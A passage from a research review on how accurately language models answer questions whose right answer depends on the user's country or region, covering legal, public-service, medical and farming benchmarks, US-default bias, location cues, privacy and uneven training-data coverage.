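| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.1 | 85.7 | 72.7 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.8 | 89.6 | 57.1 | 12.1 |

When one jurisdiction was named, the best models made almost no mistakes. Fifteen of the 17 models scored lowest on German law, but the difference was only a question or two for the strongest models and very large for small ones. A company that chooses a small model to save money may lose little accuracy for users in one country and a great deal in another.

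The near-perfect scores overstate how well these models know the law, because Yang and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave the same answer and cited suitable sources, and legal reviewers then approved it. This removed questions on which strong models disagree, which are likely to include much of the obscure local law that models get wrong. The questions are also multiple choice, whereas Curran and colleagues asked for a provision and a summary.

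Citations remained weak even on the simplest task, where GPT-5.6 chose the right conclusion 99.6% of the time but scored only 60 out of 100 for citing the right sources. A user who wanted to check the answer against the statute would often have to find the right citation elsewhere.

In the matching task, GPT-5.6 matched each single jurisdiction correctly about half the time and all three correctly 44% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, it would have got all three right only about 11% of the time. So it usually got a question entirely right or mostly wrong, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro. This might mean that the models confuse whole legal systems, or that they sometimes misread the task. Both scored above 98% on another task, in which they chose the option with the correct conclusions for all three jurisdictions. The matching scores are therefore weak evidence that a user who asked about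 German law would get Californian law instead.

### Benefits, taxes and farming

In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested language models' advice about public services in the United States, Australia and Canada. They selected 576 official web pages on health, social protection, the economy and public safety, and used a language model to write 4,097 questions about matters such as eligibility, fees and deadlines. Each question had eight options, and an answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one. Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could search the web as they answered.

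Average accuracy was 63.4% for the United States, 62.0% for Australia and 59.1% for Canada. It varied more by level of government, from 65.6% on federal questions to 62.6% on state or provincial ones and 56.7% on local ones. In Sydney, too, the models were much more accurate on federal employment law than on state tenancy law. A developer who tests one set of national questions per country would miss this variation between levels of government.

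The models searched more often for local questions, but this did not always make them as accurate on those as on federal ones. GPT-5.4 searched for 40% of federal questions and 93% of local ones, and was slightly more accurate on the local ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched for nearly every question at every level, but its accuracy was 22.5 points lower on local questions than on federal ones. On a subset of 150 questions, five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time found most of the answers, averaging 93%, while the best model scored 77%.

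All three countries are rich, mainly English-speaking federations, so the small differences between them are weak evidence about countries with fewer official pages online. Tests of tax advice tend to cover only one country. *SteuerLLM* (2026) uses 115 examination questions on German tax law from a single university, and *TaxPraBen* (2026) uses about 7,300 examples from Chinese tax practice. A model's scores on the two can't be compared, because the questions differ in difficulty as well as in country.

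In farming, the right answer can change with soil and climate as well as law. Fanuel, Marshall and colleagues (2025) warn in *AgriRegion* that advice sound in one region can be disastrous in another. Their system bases its answers on publications from verified local extension services, which advise farmers, and ranks documents from the user's region first. They wrote 160 test questions across 12 branches of agriculture.

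Developers of AI services that advise farmers have had little to test them with. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports that teams struggle to tell which model works best or whether a new one is worth adopting. The initiative it describes has begun to assemble reference questions and answers, and asked agronomists to rate models' responses for factual correctness, relevance and three other qualities. Measuring regional differences would require asking a model about the same farming problem in several regions, as Curran and colleagues did with legal problems.

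### Differences between users

Accuracy can differ between users in two ways. First, a model may give some people worse answers because of how they write or who they say they are, even when the right answer is the same for everyone. Second, the right answer may depend on the person, for example on their age or whether they are pregnant, and the model may be less accurate for some groups.

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, tested the first kind. They had a language model retell 1,000 cases from a US medical exam in three voices: a doctor's notes, a patient under financial and work pressure, and a patient who speaks of family and tradition and uses metaphors for symptoms. The retellings kept the original medical facts, and three doctors who checked 300 retellings found no fact missing or changed.

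Twelve open models averaged 63.5% accuracy on the clinical version, 54.6% on the financial one and 53.1% on the cultural one. In one case, the clinical notes record no hallucinations, and in the cultural version the patient says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Eight of 11 models correctly diagnosed Pick's disease from the notes. But with the patient's words instead, eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically involves visual hallucinations.

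The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and often added details such as a home remedy, so voice may not be the only cause of the accuracy gap. But neither length nor added medical content predicted the gap's size. In 84 cases, the retelling model accidentally pasted the whole original case after the financial version, so nothing was missing, but accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical version. The doctors found the patients' versions less realistic than the clinical ones, and Singh and colleagues don't present them as depictions of real communities. The models were small, with at most 24 billion parameters, so the gap could be narrower in large commercial models.

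Other work finds that answers change with the user's identity, but this doesn't always show that the answers become less accurate. In *Dr. Bias*, Kondrup and Imouza (2025) asked language models medical questions as patients of different sexes, age ranges and ethnicities. The language of the answers differed systematically between groups. Some differences could be appropriate, since a good doctor may give a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old different advice.

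*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) provides stronger evidence of a problem. Models inferred who users were from their wording alone and changed their answers on medicine, law, eligibility for benefits and salaries accordingly. When recommending medical help, they applied different criteria to patients of different ethnicities, contrary to professional standards. An earlier paper, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), warned that models of the time could give some users less reliable information than others and that some responses mocked the speech of marginalized groups.

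*A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) covers a field where the right answer does depend on the person. It reports that 13 models failed about 60% of 96 questions. The experts who wrote the questions kept only those that a model had already answered wrongly, so this figure doesn't estimate how often models are wrong about women's health. Before this selection, the models' answers to 249 of 345 questions (72%) counted as correct. The study also has no matching questions about men, so it can't show whether models serve women worse than men. A paired design like the one for US and international guidance could show this if it used conditions for which men and women need different treatment.

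### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model that gives the wrong rule for Sydney may never have learned the right one, or may have learned it and failed to use it. In the first case the model needs better sources. In the second, a different prompt or more reasoning might be enough.

For every wrong answer in their test of public services, Liu and colleagues gave the model the correct source and asked again. Only 2.3% to 4.8% of these answers were still wrong, depending on the model. In one such case, GPT-5.4 had the Australian government's page on the Child Care Subsidy, which covers secondary-school children who need supervision if they are 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. It quoted the rule correctly, then chose an option that extended it to everyone aged 13 to 18.

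On average, 35% of failures occurred because the model had not searched, and 38% because it had searched but not found the right page. In most of the rest, it had found the page and still answered wrongly. Liu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is retrieval rather than gaps in the models' knowledge, but the two are hard to separate. A model that answers wrongly without searching either hasn't learned the rule or can't recall it, and a search only makes up for that.

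Supplying sources was less effective on its own in medicine. Even when given the article from the matching edition, the Gemini models fell short of the guidance in 23% of international cases. Bergamaschi and colleagues say this is partly because it is hard to find the rule for one patient in a long article that covers many. On their main set of US cases, the models did better with a short extract than with the full article. A service that retrieves local guidance should therefore pick out the relevant passage rather than just supply the whole document.

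The other test is to change how the model works on the question without giving it new facts. If accuracy rises, the model already had the knowledge. When Singh and colleagues had each model rewrite the patient's account as clinical notes and then answer from those notes, the accuracy gap between the patient and clinical versions fell from 9.8 points to 4.7. Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke removed only 14% of the gap, mostly by making them less accurate on the clinical version. However, the models sometimes invented plausible details when rewriting.

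*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) found a similar failure with units of measurement. The study gave models conversations containing clues to the user's country, such as the name of a French shop, followed by a picture and a question about, say, the temperature. With two clues, the models could identify the country almost perfectly when asked, but they used its units much less reliably. When prompted to work out the user's background before answering, the larger models used the right units almost as reliably as they identified the country. The same failure could be more serious in legal advice, where a model that can identify a tenant's location as Sydney could still give a Californian deadline.

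Facts that few people write about may also be stored in a model but hard for it to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and separated facts a model had not stored from facts it had stored but couldn't produce directly. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the second group and helped most with obscure facts. Reasoning may help less with a town's parking fees than with facts from Wikipedia, since a model may never have stored the fees.

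Weak command of a language can also look like missing local knowledge. If a model does badly on questions about Indonesian customs asked in Indonesian, it may not know the customs or may not understand Indonesian well. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates the two by asking both local and general questions in both English and the local language. On a scale that adjusts for the difficulty of the questions,

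knowledge gap = (local-language score − English score on local questions) − (local-language score − English score on general questions).

If a model scores 1.0 lower in Indonesian than in English on general questions, but only 0.6 lower on questions about Indonesia, the knowledge gap is −0.6 − (−1.0) = +0.4. Indonesian therefore gives better access to the model's knowledge of Indonesia, even though the model's answers in Indonesian are worse overall. Across 13 locales and about 80 models, the gap was positive in nearly all settings. A developer who sees poor results in a local language might therefore gain more by improving the model's command of that language than by adding facts about the country.

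The models may have summarized New South Wales's tenancy act inaccurately in 32 cases because they lacked information about it or because they failed to use what they had. Giving the same models the text of the act would show whether they could apply it. Asking them to reason before answering, without the text, would show whether they had already learned some of it.

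## Assumed location: which country a model answers for when none is given

When Curran and colleagues tested models on Sydney's tenancy law, their prompts named the city, but a real tenant may leave it out. An ecologist can't run a distribution model without a location, because the model needs climate measurements for the site. A language model still answers when a tenant asks "How long does my landlord have to return my deposit?" without naming a place, so its reply has to handle the missing location in some way.

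When a tenant asks how long a landlord has to return a security deposit but doesn't say where they live, the model can pick one place and reply "21 days", a short answer that is useful if the tenant lives in California. It can list the deadlines in several places, which helps only tenants whose location is on the list. It can say that most places set a deadline, but then the tenant still doesn't know when the landlord is late. Or it can ask where the tenant lives, which delays the answer.

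A reply can also combine these. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer on how AI companies handle the subject, reproduces a crisis message that gives one number for the United States and Canada and another for the United Kingdom, and tells everyone else to contact their local emergency services. The message gives a reader in Poland no number, but it avoids giving a wrong one. By contrast, most of the mental-health chatbots in a study described in Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* gave American emergency numbers when the user stated no location. Even when the user stated one, only just over half gave the right number.

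### The same prompts in English and Chinese

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) examined whether the language of a question determines which country's rules a model uses. They wrote 60 short prompts about law and public services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", that named no country, statute or agency. A bilingual researcher wrote matching English and Chinese versions. They tested four models from US developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B).

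Each model answered every prompt under three conditions, producing 2,520 answers in total. One condition had no added system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's message. Another had an instruction to be helpful, direct and concise, and the third had an instruction to give only the single best answer. A bilingual annotator, who couldn't see which model had written each answer, recorded the country whose rules the answer mainly used, or marked it as covering several countries or as general. A second person independently coded 150 of the answers and chose the same label for 83% of them.

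The table shows the percentage of answers in each category for two of the three conditions.

| System prompt | Developers | Language | US | China | Another jurisdiction | Several | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | US | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| None added | US | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| None added | Chinese | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
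| None added | Chinese | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| Single answer | US | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Single answer | US | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| Single answer | Chinese | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Single answer | Chinese | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

The language of the prompt mattered more than the developer's home country. Even the Chinese-developed models used US rules more often than Chinese rules when they answered in English. All seven models gave more China-specific answers in Chinese and more US-specific answers in English under each of the three system prompts. But the rates varied by model. Across the three system prompts, GPT-5.4 used a US framework for 25% of English prompts and Gemini 3 Flash for 54%.

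When the system prompt required a single answer, the seven models together gave US answers to 74.5% of English prompts and Chinese answers to 53.3% of Chinese prompts. Most of the English answers that had compared countries or stayed general now used one country's rules, although the prompts still didn't name a country. Among Chinese-developed models answering in Chinese, however, the share of answers about China fell from 61.7% to 46.1%, while general answers rose from 17.8% to 47.2%. The instruction doesn't always force a choice of country, because a general principle is also a single answer.

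Wang and Suresh suggest several causes but can't separate them. Much of the English text on the web comes from the United States, so a phrase like "income tax" often appears near the names of American agencies. Chinese text about public institutions may likewise be mostly about mainland China. Feedback from American raters could strengthen the US default, and companies may add hidden instructions about the user's region.

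The audit's prompts are noun phrases, but someone with a real problem usually gives details and can add more in reply to a follow-up question. Chinese is also an unusual test case because so many of its speakers live in one country. The audit did not measure whether anyone acted on an answer for the wrong country.

Its labels also don't show whether an answer disclosed its limits. An answer that begins "In the United States" gets the same label as one that mentions the IRS without saying that it is the US tax agency. A general answer may not mention that rules vary, so an account of how unemployment insurance usually works can look complete to someone whose country excludes the self-employed. It would therefore be wrong to count all of the roughly 70% of English answers from US-developed models that compared countries or stayed general as safe, or all of the 29% that used US rules as misleading.

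### Defaults in other languages

Languages spoken in many countries give a model less to go on. French, for example, is an official language in 29 countries. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) put 44 questions, such as "What is the legal drinking age?", to 32 models in 12 languages, and collected the correct answers for 49 combinations of language and country. They measured the pull of the United States as

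US bias = share of answers that include the US answer − share expected by coincidence.

The second term is needed because countries often share the same rule. If 8 of 20 Spanish-speaking countries used 911 as their emergency number, a model that picked one of the 20 at random would give the US number 40% of the time, even with no preference for the United States. Across the 11 languages other than English, the US answer appeared in 50% of responses, compared with the 26% expected by coincidence.

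This result may not conflict with the audit, because the two studies count different things. The audit recorded the main country in each answer, and about 1% of the answers to Chinese prompts used US rules when there was no added system prompt. Mor-Lan and colleagues counted every answer that offered the US rule as a valid option, even alongside the correct local one. Only 6.5% of their responses replaced the local answer with the US one, while 17.5% gave both. In one of their examples, the model is asked about the user's telephone code and replies in Korean that the code depends on location, then lists the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. A Korean speaker in Los Angeles would find that reply more useful than one that gave only Korea's code.

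The study also measured which countries models favour within a language. A country scores 1 if its answers appear as often as its share of the correct answers would suggest. In English, the United States scored above 1, while Australia, New Zealand and South Africa scored below it. In French, France was over-represented and Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were under-represented. A country with ten times as many speakers of the language scored about 0.19 higher on average. Population explained 41% of the variation in scores.

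After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, models listed more possible answers per question than they had before. This tended to represent countries more evenly within each language, but the added answers were often American, so US bias rose. Training a model to mention more countries may therefore do little for a user in Bolivia, because the model may still leave Bolivia out.

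A model's assumed country can also affect its answer without appearing in it. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described a patient with two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The model rated the case about equally severe in every language, at 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10. But it recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic and in none in Japanese or Hindi. Its written reasoning never mentioned a country. When the English prompt placed the patient in Tokyo, emergency room recommendations fell from 30% to 7% of runs.

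In Wong's experiment, with every patient placed in the United States, the model still recommended the emergency room in 40% of runs in English, 47% in Japanese and 97% in Chinese. Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and then follows that country's medical customs, but that can't be the whole explanation, because stating the location should then have made the rates equal. The experiment used one case and 30 runs per condition, and had no doctors' judgments to show which recommendation was right.

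A model may not have one consistent assumed location. Miao and colleagues asked models to name the user's country without giving them any clues. The models declined to guess in most replies, but the United States was the most common guess, and one model named it 94% of the time. Yet when asked about a temperature or a distance in a picture, the models mostly answered in metric units, which Americans rarely use. A developer who asks a model where the user lives therefore can't tell from the answer which country's deposit rules the model will give.

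### US framing in answers to real questions

These tests used prompts written to be ambiguous, so they don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) took 3,077 English questions from chatbot logs from 2023 to 2025. They cover sensitive subjects such as health, money, law and personal safety. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered them with and without web search, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged the answers.

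An answer failed for US bias if the question didn't indicate a country and the answer presented American institutions, laws or dollar amounts as if they applied everywhere. It passed if it clearly said the information was specific to the United States or told the user to check local rules. About 9% of answers failed without search and 13% with it. The table separates factual questions from analytical ones, which ask for advice, comparison or judgment.

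| Model | Factual, no search | Factual, search | Analytical, no search | Analytical, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2% | 9.1% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 9.5% | 20.6% |

Search significantly reduced US bias only for the Gemini model, while the failure rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 roughly doubled. Ceron and colleagues don't explain the increase, but it may be because a search without a place name tends to return American pages, which the model then summarizes. Even when search supplies a missing rule, it can't determine which country the user meant.

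These rates are approximate, because people disagree about what counts as US bias. Even after discussion, agreement between the two human annotators was only 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic judge matched the final human labels on 83% of just 31 answers. If it wrongly failed 5% of acceptable answers, those mistakes would account for about half of a 9% failure rate.

### Why the two rates differ

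The audit and the test with real questions are most comparable for English answers from US-developed models with no added system prompt and no search. Among such answers, the audit found US rules in 29%, and the test found unflagged US framing in about 9%.

Much of the gap probably comes from the difference in questions. The audit covers 60 topics, all chosen because the answers depend on jurisdiction. In the other test, only 247 of the 3,077 questions fall under law. Some others have the same answer everywhere, such as whether the lithium batteries in e-cigarettes can explode, and some name a country, as in how to calculate sales tax in the Philippines. If only a third of the questions depended on an unstated country, an overall failure rate of 9% would mean 27% among those.

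The studies also differ in how they treat answers that name the country they apply to. The audit counts "In the United States, employers pay for unemployment insurance" as a US answer, but the other test passes it because it names the country. The audit's rate therefore includes answers that a reader in Germany could easily recognize as irrelevant.

The 74.5% figure is also partly due to the instruction to give only one answer. Asking for brevity alone had almost no effect. US-developed models used US rules for 30.0% of English prompts when told to be direct and concise, compared with 29.2% without that instruction. A company can probably ask for short answers without making the default much worse, as long as it lets the model mention more than one possibility.

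Neither rate describes every product. The rate for a general assistant that gets many questions about exercise and relationships is probably closer to the lower one. A chatbot for tenants or taxpayers will probably make more errors, because the answers to nearly all of its users' questions depend on where they live.

### Location in answers that don't need it

A product can give the model the user's location so that the model doesn't have to guess, but the location may then appear in answers where it is irrelevant. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) tested this with five models, 193 countries and requests unrelated to place, including 100 open-ended ones such as "Write a metaphor involving time." They supplied the country in a short profile above the user's message, in the system prompt, or in both, and counted the answers that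 mentioned the country.

When no location was given, at most 0.04% of answers to the open-ended requests mentioned the country. When one was given, 3.8% to 31.7% did, depending on the model and how it received the location. For example, a model with a user profile for Kiribati wrote that time is "a tide in Kiribati". Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the country in 16.0% of answers when it was in the profile and 3.8% when it was in the system prompt, so a developer may be able to reduce the problem by moving the country to the system prompt. The best placement differed between models, though, as GPT-5-nano mentioned the country more often when it was in the system prompt.

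In the model with the highest rate, nearly a third of answers mentioned a country for no reason. Col and Chan also describe this rate as 793 times the baseline, but that ratio is much less informative because the baseline consists of eight answers out of 19,300.

When the profile gave the location as "Unknown", one model's rate rose from 0.04% to between 0.5% and 2.9%. Models sometimes treated the word as a place name, as in "the kingdom of Unknown". A product that can't determine a user's location should probably leave the field out.

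The system prompt in this experiment told models to avoid being generic, which may have encouraged local references. The requests were also for stories and conversation, not advice. Mentioning Kiribati in a metaphor does little harm, but mentioning Nigerian banks in advice on which debt to pay off first would make a general answer look like a local rule and add details that could be wrong. However, the experiment counted only explicit place names, so it missed any change in tone or assumptions.

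Studies of other stored facts about users suggest why this happens. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that models tend to reuse words from their input. In one case, words from an irrelevant stored preference had almost no chance of appearing in an answer about a cat until the preference was included in the input. *OP-Bench* (2026) finds that memory systems often retrieve facts irrelevant to the question, and that models then give these facts too much weight.

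One remedy is to organize what the system stores. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) sorts facts about a user into 11 categories, including health, housing, finance and legal matters, and adds warnings to the system prompt. A user's country doesn't fit neatly into this scheme because it matters for some questions in nearly every category but not for others. Among health questions, for example, the country affects whether a drug needs a prescription but not how to take a pulse.

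### Cues to the user's location

**Language** is always available as a clue to location, but it misleads for the people who may most need help with unfamiliar rules. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who ask about tax in Chinese want the rules of mainland China. A model that always answers for China would be right 95% of the time, but wrong for people in Vancouver who ask in Chinese about Canadian tax. Wang and Suresh mention that immigrants, international students and diaspora communities often write in the language they find most comfortable rather than that of the country whose rules they need.

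**Spelling and vocabulary** can help narrow down the country when a language is used in several. "Colour" suggests that the writer didn't learn American English, but the writer could be in London, Sydney or Johannesburg. American spelling may reflect only the settings of a phone or a writing tool. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) studies how language models come to favour American English, so text that a user has polished with a chatbot may be even less informative. Specific terms are more useful. A tenant who writes "bond" instead of "deposit" may well be Australian, although someone who has just arrived in Sydney is unlikely to use the word.

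**Currency** helps identify a user's country when only one country uses it. A dollar sign could refer to the currency of the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Singapore. Several Latin American countries use a peso, and about 20 countries share the euro. People may also give an amount in the currency they save in, which may not be the currency of the country where they live.

**Account details** such as a billing country are more explicit, but they go out of date when people move, and so do stored conversations. According to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), commercial systems including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have rapidly adopted memory that persists between sessions. If a user once mentioned living in Lyon, the system may keep giving answers that apply to France after they have moved to Montreal.

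Network location is current, but it shows where the connection enters the internet, which can be another country if the user has a virtual private network or works through an employer's network. A phone's satellite positioning is more precise, but it too gives only the user's position, which may not be the place the question is about. A tourist in Tokyo with chest pain needs Japan's emergency number, but the same tourist asking about a tax return probably needs the rules at home. Someone in London asking about a parent's pension in India needs India's rules.

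In Miao and colleagues' test, models identified the user's country about 80% of the time from one clue and almost always from two. But each conversation was built around one country, so its clues never conflicted. Migrants often give conflicting clues, such as writing in Hindi, paying in dollars and connecting from San Francisco. A system that simply follows the strongest clue would miss the most useful information, that the location is uncertain and worth asking about or stating in the answer.

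### The privacy cost

The more local the rule, the more precisely a system needs to know where someone lives. The country is enough for an emergency number, but a deposit deadline may depend on the state, and a parking fee on the town. A system that collects precise locations from everyone to improve a few local answers also collects them from people whose questions don't depend on location, such as questions about algebra. Exposure of this information could be dangerous for some users. The Californian tenant who leaves because of violence has good reason to keep a new address out of a chat history.

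A system that stores nothing can still infer a user's location from a shop's name. Users may not realize they have revealed where they are, and the guess may be wrong. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) warns against treating inferred attributes as reliable memories unless users can verify and control them, and finds that models sometimes use personal details in ways that feel intrusive. Col and Chan add that people in different regions could get different answers because of hidden location data, without their knowledge or consent.

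The least intrusive source is usually the user, who can name the relevant place without revealing where they are. The system can use that place for one answer without storing it. For the deposit question, "New South Wales" is enough, without a street address. This also works for the person in London asking about a pension in India, whose own location wouldn't help.

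## Whether ecology's diagnostics carry over to language models

Ecologists can warn that a prediction is doubtful before anyone has checked it, because they can measure how much a new site differs from their training data. A similar warning for language models would work only if four conditions held. Training text would have to cover some places much better than others, and models would have to make more errors where coverage is thin. Someone without the training data would also need a way to measure how unfamiliar a question is, and the unfamiliar questions would have to be the ones that models get wrong. There is strong evidence that coverage is uneven but only weak evidence that unfamiliarity identifies wrong answers.

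### Training text covers places unevenly

Researchers first inferred the coverage of places from how models behave. Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text. For a text of *n* tokens (words or word fragments),

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token | the tokens before it)).

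A model that gave every token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. Less predictable text scores higher.

Dunn and colleagues collected English-language tweets from the areas around 927 airports and grouped them into more than 86,000 samples. Each sample had one tweet for each of 250 common words, which kept the topics similar. For one of the six models they tested, perplexity was 1.17 standard deviations below average in the United States and 0.84 below in the United Kingdom, but 1.06 above in India and 1.38 above in Malaysia. Population, income per person and air travel did not explain the pattern. The models are now old and had at most three billion parameters. High perplexity can come from local grammar as well as from unfamiliar institutions.

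In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) directly counted the text from each country in two public pre-training collections. They inferred the country of each of the 30.9 billion web documents from its web address. The amount of text varied more than 100-fold between world regions. The largest language-country pairing was English in the United Kingdom, with 1.33 billion documents, while Chichewa in Malawi had 546.

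That ranking also shows how rough the labels are. The United Kingdom probably comes first because so many American sites end in .com, which doesn't identify a country. The method could not assign a country to 74% of the documents, and even its most confident labels matched the country declared in the page's code only 41% of the time. A large count can also overstate coverage, just as 100 clustered forest plots carry less information than 100 scattered ones. In about a third of the pairings that Al Ghussin and colleagues examined more closely, a single website supplied more than half the documents.

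Other counts show similar imbalances. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that the training text mentions a few countries, such as the United States and France, far more often than most others. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit of text, video and speech datasets in which South American material averaged less than 0.2%. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* reports that American spellings and vocabulary outnumber British ones in all six pre-training collections it covers and in all 21 datasets for later stages of training.

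None of these counts measures how much text explains a place's rules, since a Kenyan website may cover mostly football and a description of a Kenyan tax may appear in a British newspaper. The mix of languages also matters. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) finds that changing the languages in a collection of captioned images changes which countries appear in it. Coverage is almost certainly uneven, but people outside the company that built a commercial model can't tell how much text about Kenyan tenancy law it learned from.

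### Whether errors rise where coverage is thin

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 100 questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most were about official figures, such as the fertility rate. In English, the models averaged 49% to 50% for the two rich countries and 20% for Nigeria. The three strongest, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, scored 66% to 79% for the rich countries but no more than 29% for Nigeria.

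The models' scores on the United States and the United Kingdom were within about a point of each other, but the United States score should have been higher if accuracy simply followed the amount of text. The questions may also differ in obscurity. Nigerian statistics experts wrote them, and 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from one survey report.

Accuracy varied even more by subject than by country. Across all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 96% of questions about culture and 98% about politics, but only 26% about statistics. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that models learn little from figures in the tables of PDF reports, even when the reports are public. A single familiarity score for Nigeria would therefore understate how well a model knows the country's politics and overstate how well it knows its statistics. Models may also do poorly on fees and benefit rates,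 since governments often publish them in tables.

Comparisons within and between countries give weaker support. *CARTE* (2026) finds that models know the French capital region and national matters better than the other regions, and the ordering is the same in three model families. The paper attributes this to coverage, but it infers coverage from accuracy, so the result can't show that coverage causes accuracy. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), predictions were better for countries with more internet access and higher incomes. Each of these factors explained only 8% to 27% of the variation in error, depending on the model.

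The best evidence comes from an experiment that varied the geographic coverage of the training data and kept the test questions the same. In *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models*, Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, to convert written descriptions of where someone collected a specimen into coordinates. A description might place a fungus a kilometre north of a town, near a named creek. They trained the model on different mixtures of Australian and New Zealand records and tested it on New Zealand ones. The prompts named the country and district.

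| Records used for fine-tuning | Mean error | Within 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,120 km | 5.2% |
| 20,697 Australian | 1,314 km | 2.3% |
| 20,697 Australian and 4,063 New Zealand | 57 km | 48.6% |
| 5,000 New Zealand | 56 km | 48.5% |
| 20,318 New Zealand | 42 km | 70.4% |
| 4,139 Australian and 20,318 New Zealand | 39 km | 70.9% |

Tuning the model on Australian records raised its median error in New Zealand from 50 km to 1,706 km. That is roughly the distance between the two countries, so the model may have placed many New Zealand sites in or near Australia. Adding 4,063 New Zealand records solved most of the problem, but 5,000 New Zealand records alone did just as well, so the Australian records had contributed almost nothing. A model tuned on one New Zealand plant collection also worked about as well on two other New Zealand collections, so the Australian-tuned model had lacked information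 about the place.

Additional local records helped less as their number grew. The share of predictions within 10 km rose from 24% with 1,000 local records to 49% with 5,000 and 61% with 10,000. If knowledge of a country's statistics levels off in the same way, the United States and the United Kingdom may both have passed the point where more text helps much.

Coordinates are an extreme case, because knowing where one creek is in Australia doesn't help find another in New Zealand. Tenancies and tax returns work more similarly across countries. Broad training can also make up for a lack of special tuning. GPT-5, which Fernando and colleagues did not tune, placed 59% of a New Zealand sample within 10 km of the correct location.

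### Measuring familiarity without the training data

One way to estimate a model's familiarity with a place is to measure how well it predicts the place's name. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) did this for 289 places by calculating the perplexity of "I live in" followed by the city and country. It also asked the models for the time in one place given the time in another. Llama 3 70B answered 53.9% of these questions correctly when both names had fairly low perplexity, and 29.9% when both were in the highest-perplexity quarter.

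The names were a better guide than a simple split into Western and other countries. The model did best on questions about African countries and considerably worse on North America and Oceania. This may be partly because few African countries change their clocks, which makes the questions easier. Time-zone questions therefore can't show which countries a model knows best.

When a model's training data is secret, another approach is to count names in a public collection that probably resembles it. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the four trillion tokens that OLMo 2, an open model, was trained on to decide when other models should look something up. This raised GPT-5-chat's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The substitution works because large web collections overlap, but they probably overlap least on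 small municipal websites, where many local rules appear. A count also can't show what a company has licensed privately or emphasized in later training.

### Counting places and laws

A familiarity score is useful as a warning only if it separates right answers from wrong ones. The table compares five candidates.

| Measure | What it needs | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of places and laws | A searchable text collection | Storing the index | Familiar names with the wrong rule |
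| Distance between questions | Reference questions and an embedding model | Checking the reference answers | A one-word change of place |
| Repeated samples | Only the model's answers | Several answers per question | Errors that the model repeats |
| Token probabilities | Access to the model's probabilities | Very little | Confident errors |
| Paired questions | Known rules for each place | Experts' time | Places and topics outside the test |

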